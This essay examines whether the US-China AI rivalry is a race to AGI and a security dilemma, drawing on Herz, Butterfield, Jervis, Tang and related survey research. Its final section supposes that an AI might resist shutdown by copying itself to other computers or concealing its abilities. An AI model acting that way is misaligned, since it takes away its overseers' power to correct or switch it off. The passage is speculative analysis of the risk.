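Low spending can mean that China does not want to race or that it cannot. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer chips and less capital it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. If she is right, some of China's restraint comes from a shortage of chips and capital, and could end when they become available.

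China is working to end its dependence on American chips. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to top American chips and credits the company with building a homegrown alternative to American platforms. This doesn't show that China is racing, because any country cut off by its main chip supplier would want its own chips.

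Model performance is equally ambiguous evidence of racing. The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones, and since early 2025 the gap has been narrow enough that both sides treat the companies as serious competitors. This shows that the companies are capable, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone in Beijing has decided to overtake the United States.

### The case that China is racing, or would

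The best direct evidence of a Chinese race to AGI is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. American companies started their own race without a government program, and Chinese companies could do the same. The main counterargument is about money rather than ambition.

Other writers infer that there is a race from the incentives to race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Capri writes that each side speeds up military AI to avoid falling victim to the other, and that both are producing more autonomous weapons. The weapons are evidence of a competition in military AI, but neither source offers much evidence that Chinese leaders have the fear about AGI that the theory assumes. The missile analysts reasoned the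 same way when they inferred how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build from the missiles' value to Soviet strategy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that China will make an all-out effort once its leaders wake up to AGI is harder to answer, because evidence that they have not yet done so cannot refute it. If the warning is true, it mainly supports protecting American laboratories against theft and watching China closely. It supports racing now only if racing would not alert China's leaders to AGI, or if the lead gained before they responded would last.

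### Who has promoted the claim

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Rendall and colleagues. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which they quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Loke do see a race to AGI, but between American companies. *When the Chips Are Down*, his April 2026 paper with three colleagues, traces how technology companies have used the story to win contracts and resist regulation.

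In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. After attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War".

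The meaning of "the race" has also changed. Under President Biden, officials feared that China would reach AGI first and gain an irreversible advantage, so they cut off its access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and he preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. China certainly competes for that market, but advocates who cite its exports as evidence of a race for military supremacy are treating two different contests as one.

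Rendall and colleagues think some of these promoters probably believe the claim, just as many who warned of a missile gap believed theirs. The promoters' stake in the claim is still a reason to ask for evidence from other sources.

### Copying the leader

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models ("US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...", The Next Web, September 2026). In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can save much of the cost of working out how to get good answers. The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

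There was evidence of it before the accusation. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced an OpenAI model's jokes. They add that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, since it competes with these companies and its chief executive has called for tighter chip controls.

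Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters (November 2026), in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...", quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

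If the American official's accusation is true, it weakens the case for racing. A company that copies the leader's answers improves faster when the leader does. The United States could double its pace and still be only a few months ahead of China, while both countries would be closer to dangerous systems and have less time to test them. Arbel and Tokson draw the same conclusion about AI knowledge in general, which also spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft.

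American companies could respond by blocking suspicious accounts or by keeping their best models to themselves. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down. A secret model could stay ahead for a while, but only if it were kept from Chinese spies as well as Chinese customers.

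A country that copies its rival's technology may still be racing. The Soviet Union, for example, copied the American bomb while racing as hard as it could.

### How a false claim can make itself true

Suppose Chinese leaders regard AI mainly as a tool for economic growth, but American leaders wrongly believe China is racing for AGI. The United States cuts off China's chip supply and announces that it intends to dominate AI. Chinese leaders then have reason to think that AI matters more than they had supposed and that they can't rely on foreign chips. They spend heavily on domestic chips and tighten control over their AI labs. American officials see this and conclude that China was racing from the start.

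Some of these steps have happened. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and Chinese retaliation, and warns that a cornered China could look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. The American claim also affects debate inside China. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

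Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could provoke China into a race and then lose it. They also fear that the race could cause a war, because it would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and would leave each side unsure of the other's strength. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other's AI program now, but they think an attack would become more likely if one side were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

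The third danger Rendall and colleagues describe is loss of control. Unsafe AI is faster and easier to build than safe AI, so the winner may well be careless, which could bring disaster on everyone. Aschenbrenner hoped to avoid this by using part of an American lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They recommend that the United States do more safety research, with China where possible, and share the results, since no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

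Of the three risks, losing is the weakest argument against racing, since a country that does not race may also fall behind. The dangers of war and loss of control apply whichever side is ahead. The advice to share safety research makes sense even if China turns out to be racing.

### Telling a racer from a follower or a user

| Evidence | A racer | A follower | A user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Concentrates it in a few very large training runs | Has enough to reproduce recent results | Spreads it across many firms and industries |
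| New methods | Often introduces them | Matches them within months | Adopts whatever is cheap and reliable |
| Openness | Keeps its best models secret; leading researchers stop publishing | Releases models to win users and staff | Encourages open models |
| Government targets | Dates for reaching AGI | Closing the gap; making its own chips | Adoption and productivity |
| Extra chips | Go into training larger models | Go into catching up | Go into running services |
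| If the leader slows down | Continues and overtakes | Slows down as well, after catching up | Hardly changes |

On the evidence available in late 2026, the Chinese government looks mostly like a user, and China's leading AI companies look like followers, though some would like to be racers. DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared four months after OpenAI's, which is typical of a follower.

Some of these signs would be hard to hide. American fears of a missile gap ended in 1961, when satellite photographs of the Soviet Union showed that most of the suspected missile sites did not exist. A crash program for superintelligence would need enormous data centers and the power to run them, which satellites can also see. Other signs are easier to miss, since a government could quietly take over existing commercial data centers, or its companies could train models on chips abroad.

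An American slowdown would provide the most informative evidence. If China were only following the United States, its progress would soon slow too, but if it were racing, it would overtake. Advocates of racing therefore regard the experiment as too dangerous to try. A short, announced delay in releasing new American models would be less risky, and would show how much Chinese progress depends on access to them.

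## How fear makes peaceful rivals arm

The second premise of the sample argument is that we cannot rely on the rival's intentions. Beijing can say this of Washington as justifiably as Washington can say it of Beijing. Around 1950, two scholars concluded that when both sides act on this premise, states that want only safety can still frighten each other into arming. John Herz, a political scientist exiled from Germany, named this the security dilemma. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same thing and wrote of "Hobbesian fear".

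### Herz's vicious circle

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, begins as Hobbes did, with groups that live alongside each other under no higher authority. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Each group has to fear that another will attack, dominate or destroy it.
2. To escape the power of the others, it gathers more power of its own.
3. The others are now less secure than before, so they prepare for the worst.
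4. Their preparations give the first group more to fear, and it gathers more power again.

Nobody can feel entirely secure among competing groups, so the buildup of power has no natural end. Herz wrote that "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on." In Hobbes's account, a few people who enjoy conquest force the modest to expand. Herz's circle can start without any such people, as long as nobody can be sure that there are none.

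According to Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, Herz traced the fear to uncertainty about what others intend, and did not assume that everyone wants to dominate. He often repeated this to distinguish his view from that of Hans Morgenthau, a leading American realist who saw a lust for power in human nature. If Herz is right, making intentions clearer might slow the arming, whereas a rival that craves power would keep expanding even when it felt safe, and the only protection would be to be stronger.

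Herz believed that some states were aggressors. He was a German Jew, and in 1938 he published a study of Nazi doctrines of international law under a false name to protect his family in Germany. He noticed how sharply Hitler's peace speeches after 1933 differed from *Mein Kampf*. In 1942 he argued that sanctions could have worked against Italy in the 1930s, and that early sanctions against Japan might have been better than a "war of survival". His theory explains how an arms race can start without an aggressor, but a state in an arms race still has to find out whether its rival is one.

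Herz's 1950 article criticizes idealists who thought the right creed could free politics from the cycle of fear and competition for power, including nationalists, revolutionaries, socialists and believers in free trade. The French revolutionaries expected to fight one final war of liberation, but Stirk writes that they slid into nationalist power politics when the peoples they occupied resisted. Europe's socialist parties pledged in 1907 to oppose war, but most backed their own governments in 1914. Herz also quotes a Yugoslav communist leader who complained in 1949 that socialist internationalism could hide the selfish interests of great powers.

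Some advocates of an AI race have a similar hope. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wants the United States to win and then enforce safety norms on everyone else. Herz considered a world under one dominant power as early as 1939. He expected domination to continue in such a world and thought some people would prefer the existing anarchy. But he understood why civil war had led Hobbes to accept an all-powerful ruler.

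Advocates of racing can find some support in Herz's wording, since he writes that insecurity "compels" others to prepare for the worst. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who thinks states survive by gaining power at others' expense, reads Herz as implying that "the best defense is a good offense". Stirk replies that Mearsheimer misrepresents both Herz's idea and the policies Herz drew from it. Herz favored collective security, in which states jointly defend any member that is attacked, though he thought its prospects were poor.

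### Butterfield's predicament

In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), first a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, the historian Butterfield describes how people's view of a war changes with time. While the fighting lasts, they see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right, that one was too willful and the other too proud, and that their predicament had set them against each other.

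He concedes that neither side was blameless, since saints would hardly have fought these wars. But he argues that ordinary greed and stubbornness can turn a bad situation into a terrible conflict without "a special criminal". He points out that a few nineteenth-century writers foresaw the great wars and military dictatorships of the twentieth, though they did not know which country would be the chief offender.

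In *History and Human Relations* (1951), Butterfield explains why governments in this predicament find it so hard to see. Each government knows that it means no harm and wants only guarantees of its own safety, but it forgets that its rival cannot see into its mind. The rival's alarm therefore seems baffling or insincere. Butterfield compares the two sides to old enemies locked in a room, each with a pistol. Both would gladly throw the pistols out of the window, but neither can find a way to do it.

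The circle Herz describes could continue even if both governments understood it perfectly, because neither can be certain what the other will do. Booth and Wheeler, in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, find such uncertainty in all human relations. Butterfield adds that each side also errs by overestimating how obvious its good faith is. It then mistakes a reaction to its own weapons for unprovoked hostility, and arms more than even a cautious government would need to.

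There is good evidence that people make this error. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, recounts how the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that people there had a distorted picture of Americans "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. Abbe also describes an experiment in which American adults said they preferred de-escalation in the South China Sea but generally assumed that Chinese citizens preferred escalation. Those who saw the Chinese as similar to themselves were more likely to assume that the Chinese shared their preference.

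The historical evidence is weaker because it comes from people with reputations to protect. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that before the First World War both sides had taken each other's arms purchases as hostile acts. Grey had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that blamed no one for the war.

### Whether understanding offers a way out

Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether rivals could escape the security dilemma. According to Wheeler's *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual distrust. Herz thought two adversaries could come to see that each other's apparent hostility was a defensive response to their own behavior. He considered knowledge of the security dilemma critical to moderating the superpowers' competition, but after the Cold War he increasingly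 doubted that the United States could act on that knowledge.

Ronald Reagan's experience is a good historical case for Herz's argument. In his memoirs he wrote that he was surprised to learn, three years into his presidency, that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But Gorbachev's change of policy also made the treaty possible, so the case doesn't show how much Reagan's insight would have achieved alone.

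Baker (2019), in *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation*, observes that security dilemma theorists have long relied on empathy without saying much about how it works. For Herz's hope to be realized, people who try to see a rival's fears must see them accurately and become more restrained as a result. Researchers have recently tested both assumptions.

In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) surveyed 839 people in the United States. Half rated the harm they expected from either climate change or illegal immigration, and the other half guessed how people worried about the same issue would answer. Guessers who also considered the issue dangerous did better than chance. Those who did not were right less often than chance, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones. Having them think about the worried people's emotions first did not help.

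The test was easy, since it involved no enemy and no deception. An American official who finds the idea of an unprovoked attack on China absurd is like the guessers who saw no danger, and may sincerely try to imagine Chinese fears and still get them wrong.

### Asking Americans and Chinese to change places

*Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) provides the most relevant evidence on restraint. It reports parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics, using data from 2016. Respondents considered conflicts set in the South China Sea and Hawaii, judged each side's motives and said how their own country should respond. To test Herz's remedy, the researchers asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first.

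According to Abbe's summary of the results, people in both China and the United States attributed defensive motives to their own side and offensive motives to the other. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones. Considering the other side's view made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate because they saw conciliation as a sign of weakness.

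Kertzer and his colleagues conclude that scholars have overstated the benefits of perspective-taking, which can backfire when people feel that the other side threatens their identity or goals. This is probably because people who already believe a rival is aggressive will imagine an aggressor's plans when they take its perspective. Abbe reports a similar pattern among students in Zhejiang province who played a game with money. Taking a partner's perspective led them to send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive.

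*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports another survey experiment on both publics, run in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. It prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to calm fear: economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the fact that the fear is mutual. None of the prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat. The prompt about mutual fear is the simplest form of Herz's remedy, but a few lines in a survey are a much weaker intervention than years of diplomacy.

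These findings favor Butterfield, but the respondents were ordinary citizens, and leaders might think differently. In a separate study, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and on the public, and found that political scientists overstate how much the two groups differ. He and other colleagues also ran three large experiments on group decisions and found that groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals.

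A better objection is that these experiments asked people to imagine a rival who never answered, while Herz was writing about two adversaries who learn about each other. An experiment described by Abbe comes closer, because participants negotiated face to face through several rounds of a simulated arms race. When both players were good at taking the other's perspective, they gained more jointly and reached more peaceful outcomes, but pairs who felt more empathy for each other reached fewer peaceful outcomes. The players were Canadians told to treat each other as enemies, though, with no history of hostility to overcome.

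The American results from 2016 may also be out of date. The share of Americans who view China as an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. Opinion has improved somewhat since then, but 71 percent still had an unfavorable view of the country in 2026. Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond much as the Chinese respondents did.

Abbe recommends that officials learn a rival's perspective by gathering information and testing their own assumptions against it, because if they only imagine it, they tend to find what they already believed. For AI, that would mean paying more attention to what Chinese officials and engineers write for each other, and less to what an American would do in their place.

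### How AI precautions look from the other side

American precautions alarmed China before AI was an issue. Carnegie Endowment (2013) listed steps by the Obama administration that Chinese observers took as hostile, including sending Marines to Darwin in Australia, strengthening alliances in the region and improving missile defenses. A missile defense system may look purely protective to its owner, but it threatens a country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack. Many American officials, meanwhile, thought China was bullying its neighbors.

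U.S. limits on chip exports are a clear example in AI. American officials justified them as a way to keep advanced computing from the Chinese military. But the chips that train a military system can also run a factory or a hospital, so the limits can look to Beijing like an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

Export limits also differ from the arming that Herz described. In his account, a state makes itself stronger and its rivals worry about how it will use its strength. Export limits protect the United States by making China weaker than it would otherwise be. China can tell that it has lost something without guessing at American intentions, so its alarm is not a misunderstanding. American officials could not remove that alarm by understanding the Chinese view better, because the limits are supposed to hurt China.

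Military AI fits Herz's mechanism more closely. A commander may want faster software to detect an incoming attack, and the same software could help to plan one. Outsiders can photograph a missile site but not what the software does, so a cautious rival assumes the worst. The Department of War memorandum makes that assumption easier, because a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude from it that American forces will become faster and less careful. American planners draw similar conclusions from Chinese work on autonomous weapons.

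Even measures that slow the competition can cause alarm. Protecting American laboratories against theft is among the most defensible precautions, but it requires secrecy. Beijing might take that secrecy as a sign of hidden military work, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 when he noticed that Allied journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Some Chinese experts have already dismissed an American slowdown as containment, much as the Chinese survey respondents distrusted conciliatory steps. A slowdown would therefore reassure Beijing more if Chinese officials could verify it.

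Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* gives a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States would use a large lead to work on safety. Experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and an analysis of Cold War documents suggest that feeling powerful makes people perceive more threat. Leaders with a two-year lead might therefore worry more about losing it and use none of it to proceed more cautiously.

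The second premise is therefore true, but it applies to both countries, and when one protects itself against the other, the other has more reason to doubt its intentions. The rival will react most strongly to measures that weaken it directly or that it cannot inspect.

Fear does not drive all of the competition, however. American companies would probably build many of their data centers even if China had no AI industry. One or both governments may also want more than safety. Van Jackson, in Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, wants the two countries to break the cycle of reactions but worries about whether either has defensive intentions. If one does not, reassurance will not be enough to stop the build-up, and the other has good reason to be afraid.

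## Deciding whether a rivalry is a security dilemma

The choice between reassurance and strength depends on the rival's motives. According to Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, the standard advice is to deter a greedy state. If China is greedy, the United States should build up its military advantages, make its resolve clear and adopt policies that weaken China. If China is insecure, the same measures could make it more dangerous, and the United States faces a security dilemma.

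Advocates of an AI race often claim both that mutual fear leaves the United States no choice and that China wants to dominate. If fear drives the race, racing adds to the fear. To show that Chinese ambition drives it, advocates need evidence of that ambition, and "we cannot rely on its intentions" expresses only doubt about what China intends.

### Three definitions

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis gives the usual definition, that many of the means a state uses to become safer "decrease the security of others". He contrasts this with life inside a country, where someone who bars their windows and avoids dark streets alarms nobody except criminals. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid foreign coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese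 that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis answers that the problem was the consequences of British policy, whatever the British wanted.

This short definition describes effects and leaves out motives. Taken literally, it would cover Hitler's rearmament, since Hitler could also claim to be protecting Germany. Jervis meant it more narrowly, and *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) specifies that both sides prefer the status quo to the costs and risks of trying to expand.

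The political scientist Shiping Tang made motives part of the definition in a 2009 article, *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis*. In his account, a security dilemma requires that there is no authority above the two sides, that neither side intends to threaten the other, and that both build up power that includes some ability to attack. The last condition matters because a country that could only defend itself would be no danger to its neighbors.

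Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, applies the conditions to civil wars. He accepts that ethnic groups can face a security dilemma when a country's central authority collapses and leaves anarchy. But he excludes the conflict between Croatia and Serbia, because he regards the Croatian president, Franjo Tudjman, as an aggressor. He allows that the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic may have turned Tudjman into one, but thinks this makes no difference. Tang also disagrees with Jervis, who explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia partly by its need for secure supplies. Tang treats such expansion as a sign of malign intentions even when its purpose is safety.

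Booth and Wheeler define the security dilemma by the situation decision-makers face. A government must first judge whether a rival is arming to protect itself or to change the status quo (the dilemma of interpretation), and then choose whether to deter or reassure it (the dilemma of response). In the mid-1930s, British ministers were unsure what the Nazi government wanted. Confronting German rearmament might have inflamed German nationalism, while accepting it might have let Germany get ahead. Booth and Wheeler count this as a security dilemma, but Tang's conditions rule it out because Hitler was an aggressor whether or not the British knew it.

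Once a government decides that its rival is a definite threat, even if it is wrong, Booth and Wheeler call the situation a strategic challenge and no longer a security dilemma. If two peaceful states arm against each other by mistake and both end up less secure, Booth and Wheeler call the result a security paradox, and they complain that many scholars confuse it with the dilemma that led to it. On their definition, two peaceful governments that are each convinced the other is plotting an attack are no longer in a security dilemma, whereas Tang still considers this a classic one.

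Tang's conditions are the most useful for judging claims about AI, because a reader can check each one separately. Their weakness is that a government has to act before it knows its rival's intentions. Tang suggests learning these by watching how the rival treats other countries, and by offering reassurance and seeing how it responds. Booth and Wheeler's version adds a good question for anyone who uses the term, which is whether they have already made up their mind about the rival.

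### Are greedy states the real cause?

Randall Schweller rejected the idea of the security dilemma in a 1996 article subtitled *What Security Dilemma?* He argues that if every state wants only to keep what it has, none has a reason to fear the others or to arm. If there is a greedy state, the others are right to fear it, and their arming is ordinary self-defense. He thinks greedy states cause most conflict, and that theorists who start from insecure but peaceful states overlook them.

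Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, rejects the claim that competition logically requires a greedy state, meaning one that wants more than security. Without one, states can still compete if they are unsure of each other's motives and the weapons that protect one of them threaten another. Even certainty about motives might not end the fear, because a state that wants only security may still start a war if it thinks war would make it safer. To feel safe, its neighbor would have to know that it wants only security and that it is not afraid.

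Glaser also finds a gap in Jervis's account. Jervis noted that states often cannot work out a rival's motives from its weapons and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser objects that this is bad reasoning. If peaceful and greedy states would buy the same missiles, the purchase is not evidence of either motive, and a rival should think no worse of the buyer than before. Political scientist Andrew Kydd filled this gap in 1997. If the rival thinks the buyer may already feel safe, the purchase becomes evidence of greed, since a state that feels safe has little need of more protection. Two states that both want only security can then grow more suspicious of each other without reasoning badly.

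Kydd's mechanism applies well to AI. Chinese leaders know that American companies have far more money and better chips. If they assume that Washington knows this too, they will find it hard to believe that fear explains a huge American build-up. Glaser notes that a democracy can make the error Butterfield described if it wrongly believes that everyone can see it is peaceful. It then takes any response to its arming as a sign of greed.

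Schweller's claim that greed causes most conflict is the more serious criticism, because logic alone cannot answer it. Glaser acknowledges that scholars have long disagreed about the relative importance of greed and insecurity. But he argues that the security dilemma can still matter when a state is greedy, because a greedy state can also be insecure. Restraint may work with such a state if easing its fear matters more than the other side's loss of strength. One-sided concessions are certain to be a mistake only when the greedy state already feels secure. China could well be both greedy and insecure, since it could want Taiwan and also fear that the United States intends to contain it.

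Rosato (2026) dissents from the opposite direction in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concluding that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. On that view, the two countries would remain in one whatever they learned about each other's motives.

### The Cold War as a test case

The Cold War is the usual model for an AI race between countries. Robert Jervis did not think it was a security dilemma, though many people assume it was. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he read Jervis's 2001 article three or four times before he realized this, and was astonished. When they first met, Gavin asked Jervis what a security dilemma was, if the Cold War wasn't one.

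Jervis begins by working out what the evidence would look like if a rivalry had been a security dilemma. Behavior alone cannot settle the matter, since hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile act. In that case, the archives should show that each side deeply feared the other's aggression, saw its own conduct as protecting the status quo, and would have welcomed measures to stabilize it. Fear of being cheated would have been the main obstacle to a settlement, and the two sides would have avoided much of the conflict if they could have read each other's files.

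The Soviet evidence mostly fails this test. Stalin pressed Iran and Turkey and authorized North Korea's attack on the South. Jervis finds the attack especially hard to explain by a need for security. It now seems that Stalin authorized it only because he was convinced the Americans would not resist, so he was not reckless. But Jervis doubts that any reasonable concession could have reassured him. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his absolute power at home, so a friendlier world would have been a problem for him.

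His successors were less alarming, but they did not accept the status quo either. At the 1961 Vienna summit with Kennedy, Khrushchev denied that the Soviet Union wanted to impose its system on others, but insisted that communism would triumph anyway because history was moving that way. Kennedy wanted the two countries to compete over ideas without threatening each other's vital interests. Khrushchev replied that if Kennedy meant communism should exist only where it already did, conflict was inevitable. Soviet leaders thought they had a duty to support revolutions, many of which began without them.

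The United States comes closer to the security dilemma model. For most of the Cold War, its leaders would have given up the chance of further gains for a high degree of security. But they did not believe the Soviet Union would leave them secure, so they tried to reduce its power, partly through covert action. Jervis judges that their motives were defensive but that the effect was almost indistinguishable from expansionism.

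He calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Better understanding could let both sides feel safe in an ordinary security dilemma, but in a deep one no available arrangement would make both safe, even though both may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety. For example, two countries might each feel secure only with the larger army. Jervis concludes that the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems, which diplomacy could calm for a time but not end. It ended only after Gorbachev stopped treating world politics as a class struggle. Tang describes 1944 to 1948 as a classic spiral of worsening relations, but he argues that a security dilemma did not cause it, because he considers Stalin's Soviet Union a malign state.

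Jervis makes a partial exception for weapons. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, and he argues that neither sought superiority after that in order to coerce the other. Both were driven by fear of falling behind, and greater empathy might have slowed the build-up. Conventional arms in Europe fit the security dilemma even better. The Soviet army was larger than it needed to be and organized to attack, although Jervis sees no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked attack on the West after 1950. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States responded by building larger and more varied nuclear forces, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union.

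The answer also depends on how far back one traces a state's motives. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to gain leverage over West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive. Historians can read the crisis either way even after decades with the archives, so a claim in 2026 to know which kind of state China is deserves less confidence than their readings do.

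Jervis notes that people find the security dilemma an attractive explanation because it blames no one. An executive or official who says that rivalry forces everyone to build AI avoids blame in the same way.

Jervis's account of the arms competition also bears on Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a secure American lead in AI. Jervis thinks mutual security came within reach only when leaders on both sides gave up hope of superiority in return for arrangements that stopped the other side from gaining it. He thinks seeking superiority was enough to keep the competition going, even when the reasons were defensive. A two-year lead in superintelligence would be a more extreme form of superiority, and Beijing would have strong reason to resist it even if Aschenbrenner's motives are as defensive as he says.

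### Three rivalries

The table applies Tang's three conditions and Booth and Wheeler's question about doubt to three rivalries.

| Condition | United States and China | Two American AI companies | People and an advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority above both sides | Holds | Fails | Fails while people can shut the AI down |
| Neither side intends to threaten the other | Disputed | Mostly holds, but each wants to take the other's customers | Unknown |
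| Both build up power that could harm the other | Holds, most clearly for military AI | Fails | Could hold later |
| Leaders are still in doubt about the other side | Some are; others have decided | Little doubt to begin with | Yes, very much |
| "Security dilemma" is | Sound for military AI, doubtful for the rest | A stretch | A stretch now, possibly sound later |

#### The United States and China

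The United States and China have no authority above them, and each country's precautions can threaten the other. This was already true of their military rivalry before the current AI boom. American missile defenses worried Beijing, and Booth and Wheeler note that China could easily justify its early 2007 test of an anti-satellite weapon as an answer to American plans. Much space technology has both peaceful and military uses, and in 2006 the analysts Bruce Blair and Chen Yali wrote that "there is nothing China can do to convince American worst-case analysts" that it would never adapt its space technology for war. Either country would have the same difficulty reassuring the other about its AI software.

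The condition about intent is the weak point. American officials who follow Tang's advice to watch how China treats other countries will look at Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and American support for it as the real provocation, so the two governments disagree about what the status quo is. Chip export limits, which are meant to weaken China, are also hard to reconcile with this condition.

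Someone who thinks China is an aggressor may be right, but should then argue for deterrence and show the evidence. A more careful advocate might argue that both countries want only safety, but that each needs a lead to feel safe. This would be a deep security dilemma, and it would explain why neither feels able to stop. But each government judges for itself how much safety is enough, and that judgment can change, as it did when the superpowers stopped seeking nuclear superiority.

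#### Two AI companies

A race to the bottom on safety resembles a security dilemma, since fear can drive both companies to a result that neither wants. But the condition of anarchy fails, because American companies have a government above them, even if it refuses to act. Tang allows for anarchy inside a country, but he means the collapse of central authority, and the American government still enforces contracts and punishes theft.

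The condition about harmful power fails too. A better model may ruin a competitor, but that is a normal market risk that the competitor's owners accepted. Some developers fear that a careless rival will build something dangerous to everybody, which is closer to the original idea. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. But that fear is more about an accident than an attack, so a race to the bottom on safety describes it better than a security dilemma does.

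#### People and an advanced AI

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies theories of war, mainly bargaining theory, to conflict between people and AI systems. Bargaining theory holds that two sides fight when they cannot agree on how strong each of them is, or when neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks both problems would be severe with AI, because people struggle to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work, and because a bargain may not hold after a sudden jump in the AI's capabilities.

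His argument doesn't depend on a security dilemma. Bargaining theory applies to any two sides whose aims conflict, even if both are greedy, while a security dilemma in Tang's sense requires that neither side intends to threaten the other. Whether an advanced AI and people would meet that condition is an open question. If training has left the AI with aims that require control over people, people are right to fear it, and Schweller's description of ordinary self-defense fits. If its aims are compatible with people's safety but nobody can confirm this, the situation resembles a security dilemma much more closely.

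The condition of anarchy also fails for now. Developers own the computers that AI systems run on and can retrain a system or turn it off, so the two sides look more like a government and its subject than like two states. After a loss of control, there might be no authority above both sides. A security dilemma could then arise even with an AI that had no wish to harm anyone. People would try to protect themselves by keeping the power to shut it down, and that power would threaten its ability to pursue its aims. The AI might respond by copying itself to other computers or concealing its abilities, which would alarm people further.

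Such a dilemma could be deep in Jervis's sense. If people feel safe only when they can switch the system off, and the system is secure only when they cannot, mutual understanding will not satisfy both. But developers have some influence over the aims of the systems they train, whereas states have to deal with the rivals they have. Developers can try to build an AI that does not resist being switched off, and test it before they give it any power.

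## Writing out what each side gains and loses

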